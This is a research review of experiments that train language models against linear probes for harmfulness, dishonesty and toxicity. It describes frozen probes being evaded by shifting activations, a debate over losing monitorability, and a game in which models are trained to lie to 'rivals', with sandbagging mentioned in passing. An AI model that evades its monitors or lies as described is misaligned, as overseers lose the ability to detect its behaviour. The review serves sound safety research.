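A low fresh-probe score is therefore weak evidence of removal when training has also made positives rare. If a held-out probe still works, the concept has not been removed, regardless of the fresh probe's score. If both probes fail, the experimenter can refit a probe on the original model with the same small number of positives to see how much of the drop in the fresh probe's score comes from the sample. A better test is to run both models on the same fixed set of toxic and harmless replies, so that the positives stay equally common and equally toxic and only the activations differ.

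*Grokking in Multi-Probe DPO* (2026) makes the opposite mistake, finding a hidden concept in scores near chance. It trained Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, with DPO labels from two probes. The original probes then had an AUROC of about 0.50, and the AUROC of fresh probes rose from 0.472 to 0.528 over 200 training steps. The post interprets this rise as the model learning something along a new axis. But reversing a probe's sign turns an AUROC of 0.472 into 0.528, so the fresh probes were as far from chance at the end as at the start.

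### Probe scores after ordinary fine-tuning

Probe scores also change when a model isn't trained against the probes, so a drop means little without a baseline for comparison. In Wehner and Fritz's baseline, which was fine-tuned without a penalty, the held-out probes scored 0.957 and the fresh probes 0.958.

Much heavier training can leave a frozen probe almost unaffected. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on reasoning text written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, the frozen probes'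 AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

In the successors trained on reasoning text, the frozen probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, more than the 82% to 86% that rotation alone would have left. All the models processed the same prompts, so a shortage of positive examples could not distort the comparison.

A frozen probe's average score can shift after fine-tuning even when a fresh probe is just as accurate as the original. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a model separately on 30 personas and fitted a fresh probe to each resulting model to distinguish true statements from false ones. The fresh probes were about 96% accurate, matching the original probe. On 14,400 statements, the original probe's average score fell from −0.891 on the original model to −1.242 on the fine-tuned ones. The fresh probes averaged −1.317 on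 the original model, so replacing the probe moved the average slightly more than replacing the model did. With a fixed threshold, a frozen probe could therefore fire at a different rate after fine-tuning that did not involve a probe.

The performance of fresh probes varies more when the labels depend on the model's own answers. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on question answering, then fitted new probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The new probes had a higher AUROC than probes on the original models in all nine comparisons on TriviaQA, and a lower one in all nine on NQ-Open, which uses questions people typed into a search engine. Across all models and datasets, the changes ranged from −0.052 to +0.069.

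The gaps of up to 0.03 in Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning runs are well inside that range. Their 0.770 is probably outside it, but that model wasn't trained with a probe either. Their results give little reason to think that training against a probe removes or relocates toxicity, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Toxicity is visible in the text, so a classifier can check the model's behaviour without a probe. Deception often can't be checked this way, and results from a one-billion-parameter model may not carry over to it.

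### Training a model to be easier to probe

Researchers can also reverse the penalty so that training improves the probe's performance. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' code to fit a deception probe to Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios that gave the model an incentive to lie. It then fine-tuned the model to reduce the frozen probe's classification errors on the same scenarios, with a second loss term to limit drift from the original model.

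The probe improved on held-out role-play examples but got worse at detecting deception elicited in other ways. Restricting the fine-tuning to fewer parameters recovered some, but never all, of the lost generalisation. The author gives odds of 5 to 1 that the model had strengthened some feature of the role-play dataset with no meaningful connection to deception. So even training meant to help a probe can change what its score measures, and AUROC on the training scenarios alone would have suggested that the training had succeeded.

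## Training against harmfulness and dishonesty probes, 2026

In Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning runs, the probe penalty barely changed the model's behaviour, so there was little change for a fresh probe to detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) reports much larger effects. Some models kept complying with harmful requests while their probe scores fell, and others mostly stopped complying. Fresh linear probes did about equally well on both groups.

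### Models, probes and loss

The experimenters needed models that misbehave before training. For harmfulness they chose Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused requests. They made this copy with Heretic, a tool that estimates the directions linked to refusal and edits them out of the model (called abliteration). For dishonesty they used the released version of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

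They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign replies from BeaverTails, a dataset of replies with safety labels. They fitted the dishonesty probes on honest and deceptive replies from Liars' Bench, a test set for lie detectors, using only the part with lies told under instruction. They gave each token the label of its whole reply. The harmfulness probes used layer 19, and the dishonesty probes used layers 20 to 35.

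The simplest design was a single linear probe per layer, with the usual score *z*. A second design first passed the activation through a layer of nonlinear features. A third, which the experimenters call a linear polytope, used several probes, usually 16, and fired if any of them fired. It is named for the shape formed by the activations that set off none of the probes, a polytope being the many-dimensional version of a polygon. A fourth design, the non-linear polytope, combined these probes with the nonlinear features.

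At each update the model wrote replies to 16 prompts, half of them from the harmful or dishonest set and half from the benign or honest one. The loss was

*L* = *L*_probe + β *L*_KL

*L*_probe = average over reply tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + *z*ₖ)

where *k* runs over the probes at a layer. This is the loss from the first section, known as a hinge loss, extended to several probes. The second term, the KL anchor, compares the two models' next-token predictions on answers to ordinary instructions:

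*L*_KL = average over answer tokens of Σᵥ *p*₀(*v*) log[*p*₀(*v*)/*p*(*v*)]

Here *v* runs over the vocabulary, *p*₀ is the original model's probability and *p* is the trained model's. The term is zero when the predictions agree and grows when the trained model gives low probability to tokens that had high probability under the original. The weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models. Replacing the hinge with a cross-entropy loss made little difference in a test on Mistral.

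Training changed only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's existing weights. It lasted at most 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, so no model trained on more than 800 of its own replies.

The experimenters compared frozen, continuously updated and retrained probes. After each model update, they fitted a continuously updated probe for 2,000 more steps (500 for a polytope probe) and repeated the whole original fit for a retrained one. For both, they ran the original labelled replies through the current model. The probe therefore always learned from supplied text, while the loss applied to text the model had just written.

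### Translation under frozen probes

StrongREJECT is a score from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives to a reply to a harmful request, with higher scores for more harmful replies. When the models were trained against frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the average StrongREJECT score on 100 JailbreakBench prompts stayed above 0.40 for both models and every probe design. Wehner and Fritz note that optimising a model against a fixed monitor can make the monitor unreliable, an instance of Goodhart's law.

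Training against a frozen linear probe lowered the score on ClearHarm, a separate set of 40 harmful requests, from 0.73 to 0.61 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.53 for Llama. These improvements were much smaller than the fall in probe loss suggested.

The experimenters tracked the frozen linear probe's average score on harmful and benign replies separately. Both averages dropped. The harmful average crossed the fixed boundary to the benign side, so the probe stopped firing, but the two classes remained separable. A plot of Llama's activations over the first five training steps shows the whole cloud of points shifting along −*w*.

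This is a translation. The evidence for it comes from plots, and the frozen probe's AUROC on the trained models would test it more exactly.

A common shift in activations is an easy way to lower a loss that pushes harmful and benign tokens alike. The KL anchor constrains only the model's predictions, so it doesn't penalize a shift that later layers compensate for or ignore.

### Why refitting the probe changed behaviour

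The two-dimensional example from the first section shows why translation stops working once the probe can move. The harmful replies start centred at 1 along the probe's direction, with variance 1, and their average hinge loss is 2.01. Shifting every activation by −3 cuts that loss to 0.08 but leaves the classes as far apart as before.

Refitting the probe puts the new boundary at −3, because the labelled replies have also shifted by −3, and the loss on the harmful replies returns to 2.01. For the loss to stay lower after refitting, the model's own replies have to move relative to the labelled ones. One way for this to happen is for the model to write replies that it represents in the same way as the benign examples.

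A model could also, in principle, come to represent its own harmful replies differently from harmful replies supplied by someone else. The refitted probe would miss the difference because it learns only from the supplied replies. Nothing in the loss prevents this, and we know the models mostly did something else only because a judge read their output.

The refitted probes also rotated during training, by up to about 90 degrees from the initial probe. The experimenters interpret this as the probe tracking a harmfulness direction that rotates, though the concept itself may not have moved that far. The frozen runs have no equivalent measurement, because a frozen probe's angle from the initial probe is always zero.

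Elazar and Goldberg also kept updating their adversary, and attribute information survived anyway. But their encoder's loss rewarded it for making two groups of tweets indistinguishable, while this probe loss only rewards the model for having its own replies land on the benign side. It doesn't directly push the supplied harmful replies towards the supplied benign ones. It may exert some indirect pressure, since a model that begins by complying writes replies much like the harmful examples and processes both with the same weights. Still, a fresh probe fitted on the supplied text had a good chance of working from the start.

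### Fresh probes after evasion and after improvement

For each run, the experimenters considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability, and picked the one with the lowest StrongREJECT score on JailbreakBench. They then fitted fresh linear probes on BeaverTails replies and tested them on 250 other replies per class. The table shows those results beside the ClearHarm scores. "Polytope" here means the non-linear version.

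| Probe used in training | Mistral, StrongREJECT | Mistral, fresh AUROC | Llama, StrongREJECT | Llama, fresh AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Linear, continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Linear, retrained | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, continuously updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
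| Polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

After training with linear probes, freshly retrained probes had an AUROC of 0.88 for the frozen Mistral run, 0.87 for the updated Mistral run, and 0.90 for both Llama runs. With 250 examples per class, the standard error of an AUROC in this range is about 0.016, so the 0.01 difference between the Mistral runs is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

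Polytope training lowered the AUROC of freshly retrained probes slightly more, by 0.02 to 0.04. The drop was the same whether training used frozen or updated probes, although Mistral's StrongREJECT score was 0.67 in one case and 0.01 in the other.

A reader could not tell from the freshly retrained probe's AUROC alone which Llama had kept complying. The training loss would not help either, since it reached zero in the runs with a frozen probe.

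The StrongREJECT scores are noisy. The experimenters scored the same checkpoints on the same 40 requests a second time, as the baseline for another test, and some scores changed a lot, from 0.22 to 0.35 for Llama with the updated linear probe and from 0.22 to 0.38 with the retrained polytope. The updated runs still beat the frozen ones in every pairing. It is unclear whether continuous updating works better than retraining from scratch.

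Each AUROC in the table is also the best over all layers, so a high value doesn't rule out damage at layer 19, where the training probe was applied. To check for such damage, the experimenters refitted a probe at every layer and every step. They found that harmfulness stayed recoverable almost everywhere, and only some later layers in the retrained runs became harder to probe.

### What the models wrote instead

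At the selected checkpoints trained with continuously updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies to harmful prompts, so a lower StrongREJECT score does not mean that a model learned to refuse. The experimenters had GPT-5-mini sort the replies into categories, after simple rules had caught the most obviously broken text.

More often the models changed the subject of the request. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the abliterated Llama wrote that a "bomb" in cooking is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies only looked compliant. When asked for a script that secretly mines cryptocurrency, a model wrote code that sets a few variables and calls functions useless for that purpose.

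Many replies were broken, especially from Mistral. One reply to a request for a plan to post fake customer reviews began by introducing a strategy and then counted upwards from 1. StrongREJECT gives low scores to both sensible redirections and strings of numbers, so Mistral's fall from 0.73 to 0.06 partly reflects how often it gave broken replies to harmful requests.

The loss explains a lot of this. It requires low probe scores but contains no example of a good reply to a harmful request, and the KL anchor covers only ordinary instructions. The models' behavior on ordinary instructions remained largely intact. They refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and their average on three general benchmarks stayed within the 95% limit.

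Ordinary preference training, using DPO on 750 pairs of replies from BeaverTails and no probe, lowered Mistral's ClearHarm score to 0.15 but the abliterated Llama's only to 0.52. The probe-trained models were more robust when an attacker wrote the opening words of a compliant reply for them. With the updated linear probe, Mistral scored 0.03 under this attack and Llama 0.14, compared with 0.77 and 0.72 before training. Deleting refusal directions also had little effect on the models trained with updated probes.

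The experimenters further fine-tuned four of the Llama checkpoints on just 400 harmless conversations, and all four became harmful again. The score of the one trained with an updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, which learned to refuse in the usual way, scored only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

The experimenters suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrode a small LoRA update to a model that was still harmful underneath. If so, the probe training changed what the model tended to write but left most of its ability to write harmful text intact.

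### Honesty under pressure

The honesty runs used MASK, a benchmark of answers under pressure, to measure behaviour. The score used here is the share of prompts on which the model's answer under pressure does not contradict the belief it states when asked plainly. For example, Qwen3-14B agrees that Tyrannosaurus rex was a real animal. When asked for a forceful article proving that it never existed, the original model wrote about invented whistleblowers and suppressed memos, while a probe-trained version objected that the claim was false.

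On 100 MASK prompts, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with the updated linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and 0.75 with the linear polytope. The replies stayed coherent, unlike many in the harmfulness runs, and the model retained its general ability.

Each of these numbers has a standard error of about 0.05. The two polytopes clearly improved on the original model, the single linear probe probably did, and the order of the three is uncertain. The experimenters also chose each checkpoint for its honesty score on the same 100 prompts, which biases all three results upwards. The harmfulness results in the table avoid this bias because the experimenters selected checkpoints on JailbreakBench and scored them on ClearHarm.

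MASK also counts a model as dishonest when it writes a false article that the user openly asked for. In another example, the prompt asked for a social media post in favour of a flat Earth, and the trained model wrote one debunking the idea. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model being more willing to go against instructions. That would fit the training prompts, which came from the part of Liars' Bench where models lie because they are instructed to.

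*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports no honesty run with a frozen probe in its main text or appendices. We therefore don't know whether a frozen dishonesty probe would have failed in the same way, or whether refitting the probe made the difference for Qwen. The comparison between evasion and improvement is based on two models from the harmfulness experiments.

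### Recognising harmful text and producing it

The fresh probe gave the same result for both kinds of model because it was fitted on text the models did not write. The experimenters fed each model BeaverTails questions with ready-made replies and recorded the activations. If harmful and benign replies produce different activations, the probe can learn to tell them apart, and its AUROC measures how well the activations distinguish the two kinds of text when the model reads them.

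A model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after its behaviour has changed completely, just as a content moderator who never writes threats can recognise them. A model that redirects bomb requests to cookery may even depend on this ability, since it treats those requests differently from ordinary ones. A freshly retrained probe should therefore have a high AUROC whether the model has improved, has evaded its original probe, or was never trained against one.

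The choice of examples may make the probe's task even easier. The experimenters drew the harmful and benign replies independently, so the two classes mostly answer different questions, and harmful replies are more likely to follow harmful questions. A probe could score well partly by detecting the topic of the question. Such a probe would keep working on a model that refused every dangerous request, because the topic would still be detectable.

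In one case, a Llama trained with an updated linear probe answered a harmful request with a dessert recipe. The experimenters scored the text token by token with a fresh probe. The mean score was 0.37, which they consider benign, but the highest scores fell on the word "bomb". They take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable even when the output is harmless.

The probe may simply be responding to the word "bomb", which is common in harmful text, whatever it means in a recipe. This could be tested by running the same probe on the same recipe after an innocent request for dessert ideas. If "bomb" still scored highest, the word alone would be enough to explain the result. Under either explanation, a monitor that fires on this token would be flagging text about a dessert.

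Honesty probes worked well on the kind of text they were fitted on but poorly, even before training, on MASK, the benchmark on which behaviour had improved. On held-out replies from Liars' Bench, fresh probes reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 after training, against 0.99 before. On MASK, probes fitted on Liars' Bench scored 0.73 on the original model, 0.72 after training with the linear probe and 0.69 after training with the non-linear polytope. With 100 examples per class, these changes are within the noise, so training did not noticeably harm detection on MASK.

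A probe with an AUROC of 0.73 is a poor monitor. If the scores of honest and dishonest replies were normally distributed with equal spread, such a probe, set to flag 1% of honest replies, would catch about 7% of dishonest ones. It would miss most of the lies that remain, whether or not anyone had trained against it.

The weak separation also makes the improvement on MASK harder to explain. The training signal came from probes that detect instructed lies almost perfectly. Probes of this kind detect MASK lies poorly, yet the model told fewer of them. Training may have taught the model something broader than the probe's direction, such as resisting requests to assert falsehoods, but the experiments don't test this.

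To test a probe on what the model produces, researchers would need the model's own replies, labelled by a judge, instead of supplied ones. As with toxicity, successful training leaves few harmful replies on which to fit or test a probe. Researchers could draw many samples from the trained model to find enough. If the fresh probe then scored the model's harmful replies higher than its harmless ones, that would be direct evidence that the probe could monitor that model.

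### Mowshowitz and Nanda on training against interpretability tools

People disagree about whether anyone should train models this way. In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called it "the most forbidden technique". Steven Byrnes quotes his argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Mowshowitz says researchers should train a model only on its output, and not on what they learn by analysing how it produced that output. He argues that people rely on this analysis to detect misbehaviour, and that training on its results teaches the model to defeat it. They then quickly lose the ability to see what the model is doing, in exactly the cases where they most need it.

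Byrnes thinks this is right for straightforward training of language models. He makes an exception for systems in which the interpretability tool reads one part and the reward updates another, because then no gradient directly undermines the tool. He adds that such a system could still learn to repeat a deception that the tool happened to miss.

In *AI 177 Part 2 Wish You Were Here* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses work by Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, in which the probes read a frozen copy of the model. He calls this "definitely at least better", but expects that under enough optimisation pressure the trained model would learn to write text that leads the copy to fool the evaluator. A commenter objected that the method shares this weakness with any training setup that rewards answers for passing a classifier.

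Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended this research in February 2026 in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. He argues that some goals may be easier to specify through a model's internals than through its output, such as acting for the right reasons rather than only because it detected that someone was watching. Since all training applies pressure to a proxy for what people want, he sees no fundamental reason to
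 forbid applying it to internals when it is accepted for behaviour. He thinks whether training on internals is acceptable depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

Nanda thinks the strongest worry is losing interpretability as a "test set", a tool kept out of training so that it can audit the finished model. He doubts that the tools are good enough for this yet, and says he trusts no current lie detector. One commenter answered that the detector has to be held out, because if someone trains against the internals and the bad behaviour disappears from view, the obvious possibility is that it is now hidden in the internals. Nanda replied that interpretability includes many techniques, which may not all fail together. Nonlinear probes may still work if linear ones fail, as may probes for other concepts if those for one concept fail.

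He worries most about probes that researchers regularly retrain during the model's training. He expects this to work better than using a frozen probe, but also to put pressure on "the property of being probeable" and so produce models that no probe can easily read. He thinks that after training against a frozen probe, researchers can probably just fit another.

The harmfulness runs support two of these guesses. Fresh probes still worked after training against frozen ones, and refitting the probe during training changed behaviour more than keeping it frozen. The runs give little support to Nanda's main fear, since even retraining the probe from scratch after every update left the best fresh AUROC within 0.04 of the original. But the test lasted only 50 updates, the loss put only indirect pressure on the supplied text, and it was in the retrained runs that some later layers became harder to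 probe. The experimenters leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

In the frozen runs, the probe used in training also stopped firing while the models went on complying, as Mowshowitz warned. The experimenters offer the fresh probes as evidence against his wider claim that people lose the ability to monitor the model. The fresh probes do show that harmfulness remained readable in supplied text. However, their AUROC on Llama was between 0.89 and 0.90 before training, after the model evaded a frozen linear probe, and after it improved under an updated one. This AUROC did not track the model's misbehaviour even before anyone trained against a probe, so its stability is weak evidence that training preserved the kind of monitoring Mowshowitz wants to protect.

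## A secret-bit game in which the refitted probe misleads, 2026

In the harmfulness experiments, the fresh probe scored well whether or not the model had improved. A fresh probe can also fail on a model that still carries the information, and Jayabahu built a simple game in which this happens reliably. Nobody trained the game's models against a probe, so such training cannot explain the failures.

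### Allies, rivals and a secret bit

The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter. Each question sets a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter always stands for the same value.

Some models had system-prompt instructions to lie to rivals, while others learned to do so through reinforcement learning. The reward was +1 for telling an ally the truth, −1 for lying to an ally, +1.5 for lying to a rival and −2 for telling a rival the truth.

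The probes are logistic regressions on the residual stream at the last token before the answer. They predict the true bit, not whether the model is lying. In a typical run of 1,000 questions, Jayabahu fitted an "ally probe" on about 350 questions from allies and a "mixed probe" on 700 questions from allies and rivals, then tested both on about 150 new questions from rivals.

### Why the ally probe is ambiguous

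Every question has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which the rules of the game require the model to give. The prescribed answer is the true bit for an ally and the opposite bit for a rival.

Suppose one researcher labels the ally questions with the true bit and another labels them with the prescribed answer. The labels and activations are the same in both cases, so both researchers get the same *w* and *b*. One calls the result a truth probe and the other a prescribed-answer probe, and there is no way to tell from the ally questions who is right. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

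Rival questions can tell the two readings apart. Let *s*₁ be the probe's score on a random rival question whose true bit is 1, and *s*₀ its score on one whose true bit is 0. Counting ties as half,

AUROC for the true bit = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

The second line reverses the order because a rival should hear 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. Either one score is higher or the two tie, so the AUROCs add up to 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, whatever the model is doing internally.

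The two-dimensional example from the first section can show how such a probe could arise. Suppose the first axis carries the true bit and the second carries the prescribed answer, with the same round clouds as before. Ally questions centre on (2, 3) when the bit is 1 and on (−2, −3) when it is 0, so the prescribed answer is the stronger signal. A probe fitted to ally questions points along (2, 3). Rival questions centre on (2, −3) when the bit is 1 and on (−2, 3) when it is 0, and on these the probe has an AUROC of 0.025 for the true bit. A probe fitted to both kinds of question, with the true bit as its label, points along the first axis and has an AUROC of 0.998.

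### Results on models that lie to rivals

Jayabahu's main result comes from Gemma-2-9B. After reward training, the model lied on every rival question and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time. At the final layer, the ally probe's AUROC for the true bit averaged 0.006 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The mixed probe's AUROC was 1.000 in all three runs. The table shows results for some of the other models.

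| Model | Rival questions answered falsely | Ally probe, AUROC | Mixed probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, one fixed value for rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
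| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, one fixed value for rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models never learned the game. They gave every rival the same value, which was false about half the time. Their probes fitted only on ally questions stayed well above chance, so fitting this way does not always reverse the score.

The mixed probe had about twice as many fitting examples as the ally probe, and its examples included labelled rival questions like those in the test. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so we don't know how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. More ally questions could not have resolved the ambiguity, because the labels agree on all of them. The result shows that a linear probe can recover the true bit at the final layer, so it would be wrong to conclude from the ally probe's 0.006 that training had removed the bit.

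Fitting a mixed probe also requires examples in which the model is known to lie, and researchers may have none if they are monitoring a model they have not yet caught lying.

Jayabahu also followed the ally probe through the training of Llama-3.1-8B. In one run, the probe's AUROC at the final layer stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to about 94% of rivals. It was 0.828 at a checkpoint with a 95.9% lie rate and 0.372 at one with a 96.4% lie rate, and then fell to zero. An ally probe at layer 13 classified every rival question correctly at all 41 checkpoints. Someone who looked only at the final layer could have concluded that the model stopped representing the truth late in training.

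Jayabahu compared eight pairs of reward-trained and instructed models from the Gemma and Qwen families, all of which played perfectly. The final-layer ally probe scored 0.000 on both models in every pair, so reward training was not needed to produce that score in these models. An earlier comparison had suggested that reward training was responsible, because the probe scored 0.000 on the reward-trained Llama and at least 0.985 on an instructed one, but the instructed Llama lied to only 73.5% of rivals.

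A serious limitation of these results is that the system prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt, not anything the model worked out. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model must infer the bit by comparing two numbers, such as the lengths of two queues. On an instructed Gemma, the mixed probe stayed near chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could recover a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. However, three attempts to teach this version through rewards failed, and in a repeat run the instructed Gemma answered only 73.3% of ally questions correctly. The game also uses one-letter answers, so it's unclear how far the results apply to long deceptive replies.

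### Fifteen prompts and one set of weights

The prompt experiment shows how much a fresh probe can vary when the model's weights do not change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen system prompts about how to treat rivals. The mildest instruction was to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strongest was to lie in response to every request from a rival. In this version the model answered with the bit itself instead of a coded letter.

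Jayabahu fitted an ally probe under one of the prompts, froze it, and applied it to the final-layer activations under the other fourteen. Jayabahu also fitted a fresh ally probe for each prompt. On rival questions, the fresh probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000.

The gap was widest under the strongest prompt, where the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival questions. Both had classified every held-out ally question correctly, so the usual check on held-out data gave no reason to prefer either. Under a slightly weaker prompt, which still required the model to always lie to rivals, the fresh probe scored 1.000.

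Nearly all of the apparent loss came from changing the probe rather than the activations. The frozen probe scored 0.998 under the prompt it was fitted on and 0.986 on the strongest prompt's activations, a loss of 0.012. Replacing it with the fresh probe on those same activations lowered the score by a further 0.906.

The two-dimensional example can produce a similar gap. Suppose the ally questions centre on ±(2, 1) under the first prompt and ±(2, 3) under the new one. Only the prescribed answer has become stronger, and the true bit is as well separated along its own axis as before. A frozen probe pointing along (2, 1) scores 0.736 on the new rival questions, while a fresh probe pointing along (2, 3) scores 0.025. Both classify more than 99.9% of the new ally questions correctly.

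Llama's activations did change between prompts. Jayabahu ran the same 400 games under every prompt and measured how far each activation had moved from its counterpart under the reference prompt. At the final layer, the average distance was 24% of the reference activation's length for ally questions and 36% for rival ones. The fresh probes differed at least partly because they learned from different activations, but their scores greatly exaggerate how much the change in activations affected recovery of the true bit.

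Differences in how often the model lied do not explain the spread either. Among pairs of prompts whose lying rates were within five percentage points of each other, the median difference in AUROC was 0.335 for the fresh probes and 0.025 for the frozen probe.

Jayabahu used only one reference prompt and one way of fitting the probes, so a different prompt or fitting method might give a less stable frozen probe. The records also lack the exact examples used to fit the frozen probe, and the released files contain neither its weights nor the activations. Other researchers can redraw the comparison from the summary figures but cannot rescore the original probes.

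### When the frozen probe fails

When the task changes, the frozen probe can be the one that misleads. Jayabahu took a mixed probe fitted on the reward-trained Gemma when the prompt stated the bit, and applied it unchanged when the same model had to infer the bit. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while fresh mixed probes fitted on the new task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The gap is approximate because the scores come from different sets of questions and the model lied to only 23.5% of rivals in the new task, but the fresh probes clearly detected information that the frozen one missed.

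In another test, the frozen probe failed because of the labels it was fitted on. Jayabahu fitted a probe using only comparisons in which the bit was 1 if the first quantity was greater, so "the bit is 1" and "the first quantity is greater" were the same label. Under the reversed rule, the frozen probe's AUROC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, while a fresh probe reached 1.000 from layer 16 onwards.

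Frozen probes can also miss more realistic deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) applied probes fitted on other data to two tests of insider trading and one of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Their AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes fitted on the target data, using only the 100 directions along which the activations varied most, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained information that could improve detection, but the original probes' directions did not generalise to these tests.

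A frozen probe's direction is fixed, so any change in its AUROC on the same texts must come from the activations. A fresh probe's score can also change because the same fitting procedure found a different direction. With either kind of probe, the score may no longer measure the concept the probe is named after. Jayabahu recommends reporting a frozen probe alongside the fresh ones, and fitting on examples where the possible meanings of the label would give different answers.

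### Steering with the two directions

Researchers can also steer a model with a probe's direction, adding a multiple of it to the residual stream and seeing whether the model's answers change. Jayabahu steered with the directions of the ally probe and the mixed probe.

The instructed Gemma told rivals the truth on 41.9% of questions whose true bit was 1. Steering at layer 32 with the ally direction changed this rate to between 16.1% and 92.9%, depending on the sign and size of the added vector. Steering with the mixed direction changed it only to between 36.5% and 52.4%. On the reward-trained Gemma, which lied to every rival, the mixed direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. At this layer, the mixed direction measured the true bit better than the ally direction but had less influence on what the model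 said.

The ally direction's stronger effect does not show that the model uses it to decide whether to lie. Jayabahu added the same vector whatever the true bit was, which may simply have made the model more likely to answer 1, the truth when the bit is 1 and a lie when it is 0. In two models where both rates could rise or fall, the ally direction generally moved them in opposite directions, as a bias towards one answer would. One of these models was a version of Gemma, but the records do not establish which.

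The mixed direction's weaker effect does not show that the model ignores the true bit. Jayabahu also tried directional ablation, but a fresh probe could still recover the bit perfectly afterwards, so the model's unchanged behaviour does not show whether it uses the bit.

### The prompts used for fitting

In the prompt experiment, each fresh probe was tested under the same new prompt used to fit it. Natarajan and colleagues instead varied only how they fitted the probes, and scored every probe on the same replies from one unchanged model. The 70.6% of variance they traced to the instructions therefore came from differences between the probes. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was 71.0%.

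Better-matched instructions can improve a poor probe. On the part of MASK where the default probe scored 0.374, a probe fitted with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose this probe after seeing how all the probes performed. When they instead chose the best probe using half of the data, they picked the same one in nine of ten random splits, so the choice was not just luck.

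Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much probe directions depend on wording, using the concept of whether the model is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. The direction for each pair was the difference between the average activations under the two wordings.

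Two directions from the same wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding more tasks would not close this gap, because a single task already produced nearly the same direction as the full set.

The wording also changed how models compared with one another. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, 21 pairs of wordings gave scores that rose with model size and 15 gave scores that fell. Four models is a small sample, but both patterns also appeared in two other model families. A comparison of a model before and after training could depend on wording in the same way, even if the experimenter uses the same wording both times. Repeating the whole comparison with several wordings would test for this.

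The fitting prompts also affect whether two labels coincide. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe labels a reply by whether the instruction was deceptive. If a model writes its own answers, this label need not match whether it actually lied. Let *d*ₕ be the share of rival questions on which it lies when told to be honest, and *d*_d the share when told to deceive. With equal numbers of each instruction, the two labels agree on a fraction

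½ [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*_d]

of the questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu measured lying rates of 11.8% and 68.8%, which gives about 0.785. A perfectly obedient model gives 1, and then no amount of data from it can show whether the probe detects lies or instructions.

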